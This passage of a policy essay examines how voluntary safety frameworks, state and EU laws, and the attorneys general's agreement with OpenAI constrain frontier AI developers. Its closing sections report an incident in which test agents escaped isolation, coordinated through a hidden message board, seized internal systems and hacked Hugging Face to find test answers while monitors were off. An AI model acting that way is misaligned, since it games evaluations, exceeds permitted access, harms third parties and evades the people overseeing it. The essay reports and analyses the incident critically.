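- If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it at least matches them.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

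This leaves out the case that worries people most, a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic accepts that such a race needs an outside solution. It writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

The older policy did push Anthropic to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. Other companies have built similar filters for biological weapons. This fits the adoption argument, which makes an exception for cheap methods. A later revision, in April 2026, added a check on the company by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). But Anthropic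 (2026) lists four new versions between the February rewrite and July, and no outsider had to agree to any of them.

### Companies that slowed down anyway

Both companies have since delayed their own work. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. The announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also gives a rare figure for the computing power a safety method needs, reporting that monitoring OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use when they run.

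On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to develop better protection against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

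A developer can evidently withstand a delay of a few weeks, so it is an exaggeration to say that none can slow down alone. Customers and investors may even like the delay, though the share price is weak evidence because it can move for many reasons on one day. But a few weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause that Anthropic once promised, and both companies decided for themselves when the delay would end.

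Amodei thinks that one AI company's example spreads to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best when the careful company is also the leading one. Even so, he now wants legislation, including limits on how fast developers may let AI improve itself.

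### What the laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law, titled the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

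A large developer must publish a safety framework, update it every year and send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk (ZwillGen, 2025). It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not punish employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

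Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to another California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The last change is unfortunate if the purpose is to learn which safety methods work, because near misses are more common than disasters and people can learn many of the same lessons from them.

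New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's office, the law, which she signed in December 2025, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice describes how they can show compliance. A company that follows the Code writes a safety framework and a report on each model, and updates the report if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,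 whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*).

Federal action does not appear to have displaced the state laws. The presidential order of June 2026 could not repeal a state statute. Two members of Congress circulated a draft Great American AI Act the same week, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, but in November Amodei was still suggesting what a federal law might contain. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI calls for a national framework built from what the state laws already have in common, with a stronger federal testing centre.

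### The fines against the cost of safety

In the two-developer example, the expected penalty had to exceed $80 million for a developer to comply. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, so even a developer certain of being caught would gain $79 million by not complying. The $10 million in the earlier draft would not have changed its decision. If the attorney general could count many separate violations, it would still take more than 80 of them, all proved and punished at the maximum, to exceed $80 million.

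Based on OpenAI's figure, a developer that spends $1 billion running the models it monitors would pay about $200 million for the monitoring. The maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in California's top category, which has revenue of $500 million.

SB 53 is still useful, because most of what it requires is cheap. A fine of $1 million is probably enough to make a company publish a document or send in a report, but it is far too small to make the company carry out an expensive promise in that document. The law also makes companies more likely to be caught, since employees who can speak safely will reveal breaches that the state would never find by itself.

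The European fines are large enough to matter. The 3% rule sets the maximum fine for any company with turnover above €500 million. If the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine in the example must exceed €320 million, which the Commission could impose on a company with turnover above about €10.7 billion. For smaller companies, or if the authorities catch fewer offenders, the Commission could restrict sales instead. The American railroads' missed deadlines suggest that it might hesitate to restrict a model that millions of Europeans use at work.

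In an early test of California's law, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. California has no list of safeguards that such a model must have.

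### One company, two frameworks

Three months later OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework remained in place as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI names the new document as its official framework under the California law, so it is the one the attorney general can hold the company to.

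Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and argues that this casts doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the parts it left out. OpenAI (2026), however, says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

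The texts support some of the criticism, but they also differ in ways that the critics leave out.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | Halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No deployment while the risk is unacceptable; no explicit halt to development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will use outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit" outside experts |
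| Internal use | Includes major AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use | Includes internal use in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Manipulation of the public | Left to other company policies | Included, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
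| Careless rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | No such clause |

The most serious difference is over stopping development. OpenAI copied its definition of Critical cyber capability into the new document almost word for word, as "Tier 3", but left out the instruction to halt. The new document does say that a model may be approved for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that approval could be refused but is much vaguer than a promise to stop.

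The promise to halt mattered within months. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated a model Critical for the first time, for its hacking ability. OpenAI had already slowed down and tightened security, but Not For Private Gain points out that it restarted its largest training run on 28 August without first updating the framework to specify the safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI arguably specified them in its announcements that summer, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that a rewrite was under way. Critics answer that OpenAI was improvising standards it should have written beforehand. Either way, California would have struggled to fine OpenAI over the restart, because the promise to halt is only in the voluntary document.

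The gap on outside testing is narrower than the critics suggest, because the older promise already depended on OpenAI's own view of whether a release needed testing and on suitable testers being available. OpenAI has also done more than either framework requires, though it could stop without breaking either one. In November it began letting staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its report *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

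The legal document is stricter in the lower rows of the table. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the Preparedness Framework, saying that the problem needed solutions at the level of society. The document it wrote for regulators does cover manipulation, because the EU's Code requires developers to consider it. That document's lower thresholds for deaths and damage match California's definition of catastrophic risk.

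### Does enforcement make companies promise less?

The comparison suggests that it can, depending on how the legislature writes the law. SB 53 mostly enforces what a company chooses to put in its own framework. A developer can be fined for continuing dangerous training only if it promised to halt it, which gives a careful company a reason to move its strictest promises out of the framework. But on subjects the law itself names, such as manipulation and the size of a catastrophe, OpenAI wrote more than it had volunteered.

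Anthropic similarly keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and describes its scaling policy as voluntary. It says it wants the policy to stay focused on the measures it considers most important. That is plausible, and lawyers in any industry would also advise a company not to put its ambitions into a document that a court can enforce.

Still, two companies are a small sample, and the law is not the only possible reason they weakened their promises. OpenAI had already done so five months before California passed SB 53, when it added its clause about rivals. Anthropic blamed competition and the political climate for dropping its commitment to pause, and complained of too little regulation.

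After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking for a stronger SB 53 that would require shutdown controls and independent audits. *OpenAI Report Card* replies that the company's own reforms remain voluntary and that it has yet to show the transparency it says is needed. It is unclear why OpenAI, which wants compulsory audits, wrote only that it "may" consult outsiders, or why it opposed the state proposals that Alex Bores described.

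But OpenAI may be consistent. If it promised audits in its own legal framework, only OpenAI would be liable for skipping them, whereas if California required audits of everyone, its competitors would have to pay for them too. The letter is not enough to tell whether OpenAI means it. The company's lobbying on the next actual bill would be better evidence.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree

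If each AI developer fears the others, they might sign a contract to slow down together. Such a contract would be risky under American antitrust law. Competitors who agree to hold back a product are acting roughly like a cartel, and customers can sue them whatever their motives.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers would have to prove that an agreement existed, and similar public statements by several executives fall far short of a contract. But the suit shows how cautious the companies' lawyers will have to be about any more definite coordination.

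Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety without risking an antitrust violation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because the legal danger depends on what the companies discuss. Companies that share a method for detecting a dangerous model remain free to compete, whereas an agreement not to release a model before a certain date would limit competition between them.

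The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make technical cooperation safer without giving the largest AI companies general permission to coordinate. The carmakers' joint committee on seat belts is a good reason to be wary of such permission.

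Antitrust guidance would probably not be enough for a joint slowdown. A waiver would make one lawful, but each company would still gain by breaking the agreement. A statute that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and it could penalise violations. The carmakers' braking agreement only required them to add a feature to their products, whereas a slowdown would require AI developers to keep better products off the market.

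## What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply to every large developer. OpenAI has additional obligations because it began as a charity. In 2025 it wanted to adopt a more conventional commercial structure, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. In October they agreed not to, subject to conditions. Not For Private Gain counted 20 of them in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

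### From charity to company

OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015, and it filed a copy of the certificate when it registered as a charity in California (OpenAI, 2017). Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI needed. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times as much as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary under its own control and brought in investors, who could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money. Any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that its mission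 came before profit and that it might never make a profit.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff backed him, Altman threatened to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, and within days he had his job back. OpenAI's lawyers attributed the staff's support to dedication to the mission. A former employee who had signed the letter supporting Altman rejected that account in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely. The employee said that staff were in the middle of selling shares at the time and that some had millions of dollars at stake.

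Investors then pressed for a more conventional structure. The Fletcher School reports that $6.6 billion raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted. That December, OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health and education. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general and protests from charities and former employees, OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control.

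### Why two states had a say

The directors of a charity may not give its money to private individuals. If they do, the attorney general acts for the beneficiaries, who are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to sue as a company's shareholders could. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries represented by Attorney General Kathy Jennings as "all of humanity".

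Private citizens cannot easily take over the job. Elon Musk, an early donor who now runs a competitor, asked California for permission to sue in the state's name, and the state refused.

Delaware had authority because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law sets its directors' duties. California relied on its own statutes, which cover charities from other states if they do business or hold assets in California. Public Citizen, a consumer group, pointed out that these statutes give the attorney general "primary responsibility" for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers never fully conceded California's authority. They said that its scope and the choice between the two states' laws were open to argument, but that there was no use in arguing while everyone was cooperating. Because of the settlement, no court had to decide these questions.

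When nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, regulators made them endow independent foundations with the value of their charitable assets. Blue Cross of California gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock, according to The Markup (2025). In April 2025, a group of California charities asked for similar treatment of OpenAI in a petition that the San Francisco Foundation published. OpenAI's lawyers replied that a special statute governs health facilities, and that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting because it would keep control of the business. The second point was true only because OpenAI had dropped its December plan ten days before their reply.

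The states' bargaining power came from timing as much as from law. Jennings had written to OpenAI in October 2024 asking to review any deal before it closed (Axios, *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General*, 2024). Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring past the investors' deadlines. AI developers usually need nothing from the state comparable to a bank's charter, as Koonin noted, but OpenAI did for about a year.

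This would be hard to repeat. Anthropic, Google and Meta have always been for-profit companies, so no attorney general supervises their missions. And OpenAI no longer needed the states' consent once it had completed its restructuring.

### Who controls the company

California Attorney General Rob Bonta set out his agreement with OpenAI in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). OpenAI accepted its terms, and the state agreed not to object to the company's restructuring.

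The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control through its Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, to sell the business, or to create new shares that carry a vote on directors, with an exception for some acquisitions.

Press coverage sometimes confuses this control with ownership. Fortune (2026) wrote that the nonprofit had ceded 74% of control, but 74% is the share of the stock that others own. The Foundation has the right to appoint every director regardless of its 26% stake.

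The Foundation's control lasts only while it holds the Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. That would presumably count as a change of control, in which case California would get three weeks' warning.

Other shareholders can also dismiss directors. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's charter allows a two-thirds vote of shareholders to remove a director, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This power looks small at present. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and staff and other investors held 47%. If votes follow those stakes, the other shareholders would need nine-tenths of the shares the Foundation does not own, which they could not reach without Microsoft. Even if they removed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Their power could grow, however,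 because the Foundation's stake shrinks whenever the company issues new shares.

A more serious weakness is that the two boards consist largely of the same people. The memorandum required only the chair of the safety committee and, within a year, one other director to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, filled the second place in September 2026, making two such directors out of 11, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". But some friction between the boards is surely the point of having two. The Foundation's board can dismiss the company's directors, but anyone who sits on both boards would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves.

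The memorandum also requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete noted that three of the directors it counted as independent ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or stood to gain from its growth. Directors on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties from the PBC's compliance officer and outside lawyers.

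### The safety duty

Directors of a PBC usually balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose. On safety and security, the memorandum requires OpenAI's PBC directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI wrote this rule into the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

This is a remarkable commitment for a company in a race. Taken literally, it forbids directors to skip a safety method because it would lose the company money or customers. But a director could argue that skipping it serves the mission, because if OpenAI falls behind, a less careful company may build AGI first and leave humanity worse off. OpenAI's lawyers argued along these lines when they defended the restructuring, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. A court would find it hard to tell whether such a director was thinking of humanity or of the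 share price.

The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", except to say that they include everything the safety committee decides. Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. On ordinary business decisions, directors still balance the mission with other interests, including those of shareholders.

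OpenAI has also dropped the word "safely" from its public statements of the mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar, told Fortune that the changes show OpenAI putting profit ahead of safety. The changes may matter less in court, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware describes that mission as including the safe development of AGI.

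The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter, the principles it is supposed to follow in pursuing the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomed this, but says the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to be legally binding.

### The power to halt a release

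The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) consists of members of the Foundation's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get about safety.

The SSC reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require extra safeguards, up to halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", according to Delaware's summary. This power fills a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which leaves the decision to management. It lets the SSC act on dangers that the written thresholds miss because no one foresaw them.

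Its power before release is less clear. The memorandum gives it an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, including the development and deployment of models. But the memorandum expressly allows it to halt only the release of models. Whether it could stop a training run, or an internal test of a dangerous model, depends on two documents that OpenAI has not published: a board resolution of September 2024 and the contract between the Foundation and the PBC. California is entitled to see the contract.

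Only the SSC's chair has to stay off the PBC's board, so its other members can be directors of the company whose releases they review. The PBC must give the Foundation reasonable staff and resources free of charge, including access to its models and research. If the two disagree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use these resources to provide the SSC with full-time experts, but the memorandum does not require it to ask for any.

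### What California learns, and when

The information duties mostly concern the organisation rather than its models:

| What California receives | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings on operations and progress towards the mission | Senior PBC staff | Quarterly, or more often as needed |
| Meetings on the same subjects | The Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee | Twice a year |
| A public report on progress towards the mission | The PBC | At least once a year |
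| Notice of a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state | The Foundation | At least 21 days before it consents |
| Notice of a material change to the SSC's powers | The Foundation | In advance, with no set period |

The rules on the 21-day notice are strict. A notice that omits a material fact does not start the 21 days, and one that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next working day. The rules for the meetings are much looser. OpenAI helps set the agenda and must supply "timely" information, so the company and the state could disagree about what the state should have been told and when.

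California can hire experts to examine any change that requires 21 days' notice, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. This clause does not cover model safety, so Bonta's office would need other funding to have a specialist examine the testing of a new system.

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. California's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information, and California reserved all its other rights. In principle, the state could still challenge the restructuring if it found that OpenAI had misled it, but a court would be reluctant to unwind a company in which thousands of people now own shares.

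### Delaware's terms

Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with nearly all the same substantive terms, as a paragraph-by-paragraph comparison in Not For Private Gain (2026) shows. Delaware mainly added a second enforcer, from the state whose law governs the directors, and closer scrutiny of the finances. Jennings hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal.

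The terms found only in California's document concern the state's own interests. OpenAI must keep both headquarters in California and give notice before moving either. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this among the concessions he secured, and the memorandum's preamble emphasises the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings. The location of an office in San Francisco does not itself benefit humanity at large, and the clause is a reminder that the official speaking for all of humanity is elected by Californians. But the clause also protects the rest of the agreement, because California's authority depends on OpenAI doing business or holding assets in the state.

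Both states also wanted to protect children who use ChatGPT. In September 2025 they had warned OpenAI of "serious concerns" about children's safety, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. The resulting clause commits OpenAI to "continue" its measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others, but does not require any new ones.

### What the states did not get

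No state official sits on either board, and neither state can veto a model. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell California about safety incidents, though SB 53 separately requires reports of serious ones. The memorandum also sets no fixed penalties, so a judge would have to decide the penalty for a broken promise, and OpenAI cannot compare that penalty in advance with what it would gain by breaking one.

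This puts the states above disclosure but below a share in governance on the ladder in the first section. They are told about the largest corporate decisions beforehand, but the Foundation makes those decisions.

The attorneys general's strongest tool may be a power they already had, to take the Foundation's directors to court for neglecting their legal duty to the mission. The memorandum gives those directors specific powers over safety, so a court could judge them on how they use those powers. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks on other companies. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC, and relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than on the memorandum or charity law.

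### One risky release

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on 1 February. Its tests put the model just below the High level for biological weapons, so the Preparedness Framework would allow release without the safeguards required for a High model. Two of the testers think the tests understate the danger.

Management can hold the model back, but does not have to. The PBC's board can overrule management, and because this is a safety question, its directors must ignore the lost revenue. The SSC can ask for more tests, require stronger safeguards or halt the release, even though the model is under the threshold. If the SSC allows the release, the Foundation's board could still replace the company's directors, but nine of its 11 members are currently company directors themselves and would be voting on their own seats.

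California and Delaware have no role in this sequence. A model release is not one of the changes that require notice, so the states would learn of it when the public did. If the last quarterly meeting was in mid-January, the next would be in mid-April, ten weeks after the release. Officials could ask for an earlier meeting, but they would first have to learn about the two testers, most likely through a call from one of the testers.

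If someone does call in January, Bonta could go to court before the release, but he would have to show that the directors were breaking a duty, for example by taking revenue into account or refusing to look at the evidence. If the Safety and Security Committee had read the testers' objections and honestly found the risk acceptable, it would probably win, even if it was mistaken. Not For Private Gain urged the states to require that such decisions be recorded in writing at the time. The memorandum does not require this, and without records it would be difficult to prove what the directors had considered.

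The structure therefore depends almost entirely on the SSC. The states can punish the committee if it neglects its job, but they are badly placed to notice the neglect in time.

### Did charitable control survive?

OpenAI's lawyers defended the restructuring as the only way to keep up with competitors. Meta was planning to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025, and Google $75 billion, on AI and the computing behind it. Many investors had declined to invest in OpenAI because its shares were so unusual. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would develop AGI instead. They compared the new arrangement to Mozilla, a nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser. They also said the Foundation would have money to spend, instead of a claim on profits that might never come.

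Critics doubt that OpenAI was short of investors. Obsolete cites an earlier Bloomberg report that OpenAI had more offers than it could take in its October 2024 funding round. Both accounts could be true, since some investors may refuse a deal that others compete for. The economist Luigi Zingales argued that limiting returns to 100 times the original investment hardly discourages anyone. That seems right for most investors, although the terms OpenAI had already accepted left it little choice by 2025.

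The legal objection concerns what duties directors have and to whom they owe them. The old subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission before profit in every decision, but the mission now comes first only on safety and security. The nonprofit used to manage the business and now chooses the people who do. Shareholders, rather than attorneys general, enforce a PBC's duty to its public purpose. According to Obsolete, legal scholars could find no case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting that duty.

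Lovely also reports that legal experts told him OpenAI should have had to show that the change would advance its mission. The California memorandum contains no such finding. It relies instead on OpenAI's representation that the deal was fair to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view".

Much of the disagreement comes from what the outcome is compared with. The nonprofit gained a great deal relative to OpenAI's plan of December 2024, which would have left it no control of the company and the states almost no oversight, but it lost ground relative to the 2019 structure. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found the outcome largely consistent with the status quo. The critics at Not For Private Gain conceded that the states might supervise OpenAI more closely in practice than before, because regular meetings have replaced a power they seldom used.

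The financial result is also mixed. In January 2025, press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The nonprofit ultimately received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Part of the increase came from OpenAI's rising value. At the October valuation of roughly $500 billion, the stake proposed earlier would have been worth between $44 billion and $96 billion, so the larger share accounts for between $34 billion and $86 billion of the increase. The attorneys general can probably take some credit for the larger share.

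In return the nonprofit gave up all profits above the investors' limits. An investor who put in $1 billion under a 100-fold limit could never receive more than $100 billion, and the nonprofit would have received the rest. That right would have been worth an enormous amount if AGI transformed the economy, but little if OpenAI became merely a very large company. The Foundation got a partial replacement, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for favouring speed over caution. The effect on any one release is probably small because OpenAI measures the price at the end of the 15 years, but the Foundation's ordinary shares give it the same incentive throughout.

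Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* takes the harsher view that OpenAI has operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, whatever is written in its documents. If so, the nonprofit lost control before the restructuring began. The board that dismissed Altman had all the formal power that critics now want restored. Support from a state attorney general might have strengthened the board's position, but a court probably could not have made several hundred employees stay.

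## The first year of the OpenAI agreement

The agreement left supervision of OpenAI's models mainly to the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee has delayed some models, but no public record shows that it had any part in the decisions that came before the year's most serious accident, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Two formal delays

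The best evidence that the arrangement works comes from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's leaders. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in May that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back, according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain cites.

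Accepting a delay is a real concession for a company in a race. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee existed before the agreement, so the delays may also predate the agreement. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for things that management did not mind giving.

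Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, gave less reassuring testimony. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was narrow, but his answer left out the power the agreement gives the nonprofit's committee to overrule the company on safety.

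EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit the deal in light of the trial evidence, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

### How the Hugging Face incident unfolded

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents on isolated computers, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share, to look for the answers to the test.

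About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of the agents joined the attack. They reached five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

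OpenAI published a summary and a longer technical report on 26 August. They give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this date, an internal team saw some of the messages and internet access |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
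| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Regained internet access | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, which had announced the attack the day before, whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
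| 19 July | Took control of an internal research cluster | Investigated a new alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |
| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the prototype |

OpenAI took 55 days from the first unauthorised internet access to understand what its agents had done, and then told the public within a day. It failed mostly by not noticing what was happening sooner, and by not passing on what people had noticed.

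According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff who answered the alert on 27 June worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the next alert did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the incident should never have happened and admits that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to it. The summary says that some of those warnings "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

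### A safety method that nobody switched on

OpenAI already had a method that might have caught the agents. Its monitors read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of cheating or sabotage. Before July, the monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these hacking tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

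That estimate probably overstates the monitors' performance a little, because OpenAI improved them after the incident, using what it had learned about which behaviour to look for. But it is hard to see a good reason for leaving them off, since a monitor that only watches would not spoil a test of hacking ability the way a filter that blocks hacking would.

This looks like the adoption problem inside a single company. A safety method existed and OpenAI had praised it in public, but the most dangerous work went ahead without it. OpenAI says that its monitoring programme had concentrated on staff who used the models for coding. In the first section, the explanation was that a developer skips a safety method because it costs too much. Monitoring does take a lot of computing power, but OpenAI has not reported that anyone weighed the cost and decided against it.

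California makes the more serious allegation that an internal culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If managers knowingly took the risk to save money, a larger penalty should deter them. If they did not understand the risk, a penalty would help only by making them check more carefully, and a plain rule requiring monitoring for certain tests would work better. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

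### Was it foreseeable?

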